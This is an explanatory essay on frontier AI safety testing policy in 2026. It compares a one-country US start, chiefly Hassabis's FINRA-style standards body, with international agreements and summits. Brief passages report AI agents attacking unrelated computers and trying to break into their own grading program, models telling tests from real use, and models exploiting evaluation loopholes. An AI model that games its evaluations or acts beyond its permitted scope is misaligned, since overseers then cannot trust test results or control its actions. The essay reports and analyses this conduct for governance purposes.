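# Starting AI safety testing in one country or waiting for an international agreement: the arguments and the record

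## The choice between national testing and an international agreement

Frontier AI testing means checking the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before the public can use them. One country can set up testing at home and hope that others follow, or governments can negotiate first and begin once enough of them have agreed. The choice became an active political issue in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States take the first step. Governments have faced similar choices over spray cans, oil tankers, aircraft and genetic engineering, and the results are some of the best available evidence on what to do now.

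### Frontier models and what the tests look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. A legal rule needs a more precise definition, which could be based on the amount of computation used in training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard. The paper gave a reason for using this crude proxy, which is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy, but people often learn what a model can do only after training. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, instead proposed using test scores, with thresholds that the testers update as models improve.

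The case for test scores has grown stronger since Belfield wrote. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology site. A threshold at that level would have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. But test scores come too late to help a regulator who wants to step in before a training run.

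Few organisations can build such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In late 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the field, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubted that anyone else would catch them. Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs from London for its American parent, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. After the United States, China matters most here. Its developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model attracted a lot of attention in July (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Companies in France, Canada and South Korea also make general-purpose models, but not the leading ones.

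Testers look for a short list of things. For cyberattacks, they want to know whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software; Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. For biological weapons, they ask whether the model would give a novice meaningful help. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because their own tests could not rule that out. Hassabis also wants tests for deception and for attempts to get round safety guardrails. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

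Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this. There was a warning sign the following summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them, according to an August investigation by the evaluator METR described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

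Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI safety testing with the government crash tests that carmakers face. The purpose is similar, but the method is less reliable for AI because models, unlike cars, can increasingly tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found, and some exploit loopholes in the evaluation. A good result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a bad result is that it is unsafe.

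### What a government can do with a bad result

A frontier testing regime is a standing arrangement for such checks, with rules on who tests, when, and what follows from a failure. Without rules on what follows, testing only produces information. Belfield lists milder and harsher responses to a failure. A regulator can demand more tests, require extra safeguards around the model, send it back for further training, or refuse permission to release it. Amodei would let the government reverse a release as well as block one, though only for risks in his four areas. None of these responses work well once an open-weight model has been released, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and no developer or government can recall the copies. Those models have to be checked before release for the check to have much effect.

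The United States has already shown that it can stop a model without having a testing regime. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed, with no protocol to guide either side. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted. A testing regime would let a company know in advance how its model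 would be tested and which results would get it stopped.

### Why the problem crosses borders

Three terms from economics recur in this dispute, and a block of flats with old wiring illustrates all of them. A tenant who ignores a faulty socket saves the price of an electrician, but the people upstairs bear part of the fire risk. That risk is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Fire safety is a public good for the building, because nobody can keep a tenant from enjoying it and one tenant's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. But each tenant pays for his own repairs and is tempted to leave the expense to the neighbours. The tenants then have a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted but each has a reason to hold back.

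An AI model built in California can help a criminal in one country attack a hospital in another, though neither country had any part in the decision to release it. The benefits of safety work also cross borders. If a developer repairs a dangerous flaw before release, users everywhere get the repaired version. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will underinvest in safety because they pay the full cost and capture only part of the benefit, and that states are likewise tempted to free-ride on one another's efforts. Competition makes this underinvestment worse. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is meaningfully regulated.

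If every country gains from safety but would rather others paid for it, countries deciding separately will do too little. The argument for an international agreement is based on this reasoning, which seems good on its face. The comparison with the flats is misleading in some respects, though.

Countries differ in how much they have at stake and in what they can afford to spend. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor with enough at stake and enough resources to gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. Someone who owned half a building, for example, would repair its shared wiring even if the other owners paid nothing. The United States may be in that position, since it is home to the leading AI developers and to many of the computers an attacker would target. If it is, the risk of free riding is no reason for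 it to wait.

A country that provides safety out of self-interest can also do so in a form that mainly benefits itself. The June order was meant to keep two models from foreigners, which protects Americans and does little for anyone else. Test methods that a government keeps secret are, in the same terms, a club good, meaning that many could use them at once but the owner can exclude others. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since some safety work also advances dangerous capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations and some verification methods as safety work that reveals very little when shared, and notes that Boeing and Airbus share safety information though they compete for the same customers.

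A country that slows its own developers might tempt a rival to speed up. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, models two rivals who can each pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Under some values both pause. Under others both would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit it, or both race regardless, or the leader pauses while the other races. Reassurance can solve the case of mutual fear but does nothing for two parties who would race anyway, so whether it would help depends largely on which case describes the United States and China. However, the model is about pausing, and the test Hassabis has in mind, which would take up to 30 days before release, is a far smaller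 sacrifice.

### The range of options

At one end, a single country tests the models sold or built on its territory and does nothing more. Its testing rule can still apply to foreign companies if it is a market-access rule, which every product sold in the country must meet, wherever it was made.

A country can also start testing alone and invite others to join. Under Hassabis's plan, Americans would build the tests and show that they work, and he hopes that other countries would then reach a consensus around them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that three heads of AI laboratories, including Hassabis and Amodei, want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, though they disagree about who should have the final say on a release.

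A coalition goes further, since several states adopt common rules from the start without waiting for the rest. Amodei wants democracies to form one, share advanced chips within it, deny those chips to adversaries, and admit other countries as they accept its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

The broadest option is an agreement that binds nearly everyone, or at least everyone who could build a frontier model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) starts from the premise that no single country can manage a global problem, and proposes a United Nations scientific panel to guide and coordinate the work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale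 of AI training and halt dangerous research. Their proposal addresses whether anyone should build certain systems at all, which pre-release testing cannot settle.

These options can also be stages of one plan. Belfield proposes starting with domestic rules, which an international agency would harmonise and monitor. A chips agreement would then back the agency by barring states without certified rules from importing the most advanced hardware. He expects the process to take years or decades.

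### Where to end up and what to do first

Much of the public argument confuses the question of which arrangement would be best in the end with the question of what a government should do first. Hassabis, Amodei, Belfield and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* all support an eventual international arrangement. The global nature of AI risk is a reason to want one, but it doesn't show that a country should wait for one before acting. The opposite mistake is to treat national testing as justified because it is better than nothing. The leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman, in *AI – Who Must Lead?*, reads Hassabis as having concluded that starting in one country is better than not starting at all. That is surely right, but the comparison that matters is with waiting, which might still end in a treaty.

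A little algebra shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that an effective agreement would be worth V. Its chance of coming about is p if the leading country waits and q if that country begins testing first. Home testing is worth n in the meantime, and going first costs c. Starting first is then the better choice when

n − c > (p − q)V.

If going first cut the chance of an agreement from 30% to 20%, national testing would have to be worth more than a tenth of the agreement's value, after costs. If going first left the chance unchanged or raised it, any testing worth more than its cost would justify starting. Nobody can measure these quantities with much confidence. By this reasoning, though, going first is worse than waiting only if testing costs more than it is worth at home or makes an agreement less likely.

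Starting in one country could help or hurt the chances of an international agreement, and there are reasonable arguments for both views. A working national regime gives negotiators tests that have already been used on real models and officials who know how to run them. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that a great power acting alone can intensify the race and undo part of the good it does. China's reaction to a later plan of Amodei's gives that warning some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described this as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. However, that plan came with tighter chip controls aimed at China, so the reaction is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a testing rule that treated American and Chinese models alike.

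A government can test models at home and pursue international cooperation at the same time. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later it had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Around the same time the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was urging American officials to use a September dialogue with China to discuss loss of control, without expecting a treaty from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that countries can cooperate without identical rules, so long as somebody attends to the gaps between those rules.

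The disagreement, then, is about the order of the steps, how much effort goes into each, and whether one should be conditional on the other. The last point is the most sharply disputed. A government that will test at home only after others have signed gives a veto to every country whose signature it needs. The usual defence of waiting is that a promise to act if others do has bargaining value, which a country loses by acting regardless. That seems a fair point about a pause in development, where the sacrifice might be large, but it is much weaker for testing. Belfield reckons that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model, so a promise to test would have little bargaining value.

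## The 2026 proposal for an American standards body

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work the following month and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The essay starts from his belief that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. Companies and countries are racing towards it, so the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He thinks researchers need time to catch up, and the testing plan is meant to help provide it.

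### What Hassabis proposed

The United States would set up a Standards Body. This could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that polices its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Most of the money would probably come from AI companies, because the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power to run large tests. It would work with federal agencies and National Laboratories on tests that involve national security.

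The body would choose benchmarks, meaning standard tests that produce a score, and set thresholds on them. Any model above the thresholds would count as a frontier model and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, defend their systems against intruders, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Startups and universities whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt. The thresholds would move as models improve. If they rise with the best models, a model that counts as frontier today could be exempt in a year, though it would be no less dangerous. Hassabis doesn't address this problem. Fixed thresholds would avoid it, but they would cover more and more small developers.

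Review would be voluntary at first. Labs would share each model with the body up to 30 days before release. Kahn reported this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets only a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model three days before launch would still comply. The testers would look for dangerous abilities and deception, and would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and model reasoning written in text people can read. The labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them from the labs, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

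Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter to begin with, which may be too slow. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that model generations are now weeks apart, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This requirement would turn an advisory service into a testing regime, but it is the least detailed part of the plan. Hassabis wrote that it "could quickly follow", but he didn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough or what evidence they would need. The requirement could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. It would put strong pressure on a foreign company that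 sells access to its model, since the company couldn't offer the model in the United States unless it passed. It would have less effect on an open-weight model, since a ban on American deployment wouldn't remove copies from servers in other countries.

The body could also tighten its requirements if the dangers grew, or coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Coordinating a slowdown is a much larger power than testing, because it affects what companies build as well as what they release. It is also a good reason to involve the federal government, since competitors who agree on their own to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.

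Hassabis discusses international cooperation in two sentences. He expects the American effort to be a strong starting point for shared standards, and he hopes it will also spur other countries to agree on how to manage the most serious risks while giving everyone access to the benefits. He describes no mechanism for this, such as seats for foreign governments or mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results.

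### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules for the firms, examines their conduct and fines violators, and the firms fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC generally has to approve FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal penalties to it. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Hassabis's proposed body would have no such power during its voluntary stage.

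According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This explains why a White House plan of the same month would have put AI testing under a financial regulator. But Congress wrote that authority for securities markets, and it seems unlikely to cover AI models without a new law.

FINRA's record gives some cause for concern. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but in the first year it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities lawsuits, identified from public records alone at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

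AI testing would also be harder than supervising brokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that tests of frontier models would soon produce national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has done. A body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's best targets for spies. They therefore want rules on what to classify in place before the first sensitive finding. They also doubt that a certificate for one model on one day means much, because the tests are immature and models change quickly. They would instead certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring.

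### The argument for starting in one country

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument in the essay is roughly this:

1. AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and grave risks may soon follow.
2. When the stakes and the uncertainty are both this high, the sensible course is to proceed with caution, which includes testing models before release.
3. The United States has the economic and technical standing to build a good testing body.
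4. A working American body would help other countries to agree on shared standards.
5. Therefore the United States should take the first step.

Hassabis states or clearly implies all of these premises, but he doesn't say what would happen if the United States waited. Without that, his argument shows that American testing would be useful, but not that it should come before an agreement. Kellerman fills the gap by writing that Hassabis proposed a purely American initiative because he knew how hard it is to get any global cooperation. This is plausible, but it is her inference, and he wrote only that the United States is well placed to begin. She also quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who took Hassabis's main point to be that self-regulation could produce a capable safety team without years of waiting. That is mainly an argument for a private body over a government agency, and it has little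 to do with whether one country or many should start.

Some evidence suggests that Hassabis had not given up on cooperation. At the June summit of the G7, a group of large democracies, he asked for a US-led body that would ideally work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

People with very different plans give reasons not to wait for an international agreement. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an international AI agency that involves the United Nations, but write that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs article in Greek translation, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development.

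But none of them concludes that one country should go first. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of committed states and not let the United States or China delay the process. Trager proposes a new international standards organisation, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Because treaties are slow, there is reason not to wait for one, but this supports starting with a coalition as much as starting in one country.

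Only the third premise can support a national start, and the case it makes is fairly strong. The leading labs are American, so the US government can require tests of their models without other countries' consent. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that no private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on biological and nuclear weapons.

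### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Amodei proposes that the government test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Testing would be mandatory from the start for models above a threshold of computation. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect several private organisations to run them. The power to block releases would cover only his four areas of risk, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism in how it is used. Companies would have to guard their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents. In 2023 and 2024 he preferred disclosure rules, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have required the wrong things. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and that later systems may need stricter ones.

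A draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress would give the government much narrower powers over AI models than it has over aircraft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. An aircraft maker has to show that a design is safe before an airline can fly it. Under this bill, a developer could release its model unless the government won in court, so most of the burden of proof would fall on the government.

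In the Financial Times on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would be international from the outset and include governments, independent experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. One of his models is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up by the world's governments in 1957, which kept working while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. He also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had earlier likened the forum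 to the Financial Stability Board, a body he once chaired that the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. Carney made the comparison at the G7 summit.

The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but, as SiliconANGLE notes, outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre where a company trains a model. Instead of inspection, Altman would rely on the threat that a country that breaks the rules could lose the use of the models. The G7 leaders had reason to take this threat seriously, because the United States had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models only days before they met. It is a good incentive for a country with no frontier developer of its own, but a much weaker one for China, which has several.

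OpenAI would give the US government less power than Amodei would. In OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release once it had the staff and equipment to do so. The evaluations would be mandatory, but the office could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If the office missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a sequence from state laws to a national standard to a US-led global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). By September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI was asking for complementary national and international standards, with the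 United States in the lead. OpenAI's plan therefore resembles Hassabis's more than Altman's article alone would suggest.

### Objections to the plan

Many critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Large labs could favour tests that suit their own models, or procedures that a smaller rival can't afford. FINRA's critics complain that it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. An AI body could be both unfair to smaller developers and too gentle with its funders.

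Hassabis's plan offers some protection against this by exempting everything below the frontier, putting open-source representatives on the board and eventually replacing the tests that the labs helped to write. But a startup loses the exemption once it becomes a serious competitor, and then has to meet standards that its rivals helped to shape. Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, in which AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. This seems better because it relies less on a board's good faith, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards and, presumably, for much of the testing.

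It would be hard to keep the standards body independent, even with honest people in charge. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 crisis, when sellers paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA's rules require members from outside the industry to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but those outsiders can develop conflicts of interest over time.

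Access is as much of a problem as money. Labs now give evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year contracts that tie funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for, it said, mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that evaluators without formal rights are in a weak position, because they rely on the goodwill of a company and its staff.

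Other countries would have no formal voice in an American body. Chesterman and Hall made this complaint about Altman's forum a week before Hassabis published, and it applies at least as well to his plan. They argue that most states can't regulate frontier AI themselves and that many will import rules they had no part in making. Nguyen and colleagues think even close allies would hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and would reserve seats for them from the start. Reserved seats might satisfy Japan or Britain, but they offer nothing to countries outside the alliance.

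A rule about the American market leaves every other government free to run its own tests. But Hassabis wants the American tests to become the basis of international ones, and the more that happens, the stronger the objection that other countries have no seats on the body. A standard can still spread to countries that had no seat. Kahn points out that many countries' medicines regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration.

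The remaining objection is that private testers have no public authority. Brookings gives two examples from finance of governments enforcing standards that would otherwise be only suggestions. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee writes capital rules for banks, and national regulators make banks follow them.

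The later stage of Hassabis's proposal, which would require models to pass testing before deployment, would supply this authority if it ever came. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that the proposal lacks independent audits and a clear and precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one, though he accepted that there were pragmatic reasons to begin voluntarily. Kahn thinks the voluntary start was politically astute, because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI. Even a mandatory rule would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military, since that government would have no interest in American customers.

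### From a White House review to an industry plan

Microsoft's chief executive soon endorsed the essay's proposal, and both Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, Kahn reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Three days after the essay was published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the SEC would have overseen the new body.

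Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may well be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

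The three companies were already talking before Amodei called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

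The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how labs should carry out their existing promises and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do everything. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the rules could apply to them if their models crossed the threshold. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former science adviser to President Biden, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

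The authority would keep the self-regulation in Hassabis's plan but drop the federal supervision, making it something like FINRA without the SEC. Its enforcement powers are still undefined, and the companies have announced no path to a legal requirement. The objections about capture and public authority are therefore stronger against this body than against the one Hassabis proposed.

By early December 2026 there was no confirmed launch. The companies' own timetable allowed for this, but nearly five months of work in one country had not produced a working body. The delay came from American politics, and no foreign government was in a position to cause it. Anyone who favours a national start because international talks are slow has to allow for domestic delays too.

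Meanwhile, the federal approach remains voluntary and includes an accord on AI safety that Trump presented in September. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law". Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and a way to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a survey of the rules by Tam, a lawyer.

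## International talks on AI safety and why they have produced no testing regime

Governments had been holding talks on AI safety for more than two and a half years when Hassabis published his plan. The talks have so far produced a series of declarations, a scientific panel and one treaty, none of which requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. Anyone who would wait for an international agreement needs to explain this record and give some idea of how long the wait might be.

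### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a major diplomatic achievement because Britain had brought in China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as the United States and the European Union. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration saying that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and several leading developers backed a voluntary plan to test models before and after release. The UK government announced that governments would have a role in the tests most critical to national security and public safety. China did not take part in the plan.

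The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to a testing regime than any summit since. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds, which a testing regime would need, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign the countries' statement.

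Governments still had not produced the shared thresholds when they met in Paris in February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was mostly about other subjects. China was among the 58 countries that signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The two gave nearly opposite public reasons. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech at the summit, according to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025).

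More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of countries signing summit declarations roughly tripled, while the promises on testing shrank. Some of the growth came from the wider range of subjects, which gave more countries a reason to attend, but the growth also suggests that nearly every government will sign a text on AI if it requires very little.

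### One treaty and a scientific panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first treaty on AI. Britain helped to negotiate it, and the Alan Turing Institute in London designed an impact assessment method to go with it, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Each party must adopt measures to manage the risks of AI systems, including a requirement to test them before first use "where appropriate". But each party decides what is appropriate, and need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Since the treaty's purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a government could probably comply without testing a frontier model for help with biological weapons.

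In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where the panel presents its reports, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week before Hassabis's essay. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules or inspect anything. In February 2026 the United States nevertheless voted against appointing its members and called the panel an overreach by the UN.

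### The appeals of autumn 2026

On 21 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The institution would also convene governments whenever AI systems crossed defined levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

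Stubb would like the institution to resemble the IAEA and belong to the UN. But he is willing to leave the UN link open so that nobody rejects the idea on that ground alone, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that companies could carry on as before in the meantime. He said the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). His point also applies to several signatories, including Germany and Canada, which don't need a UN institution before they can require tests of models sold in their own countries.

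Macron's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published on 9 November, has more practical detail, and companies signed it too. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways to shut the models down, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)).

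Six countries and ten companies signed at first. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the outside testing applies only "where appropriate", that there are no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, had nothing against the contents but said they would never work without regulators to follow them up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

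Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). That requirement would make the Call much stronger. But only a national government or the EU can close its market to a product, so Macron's idea would depend on the kind of domestic law that the Call doesn't require.

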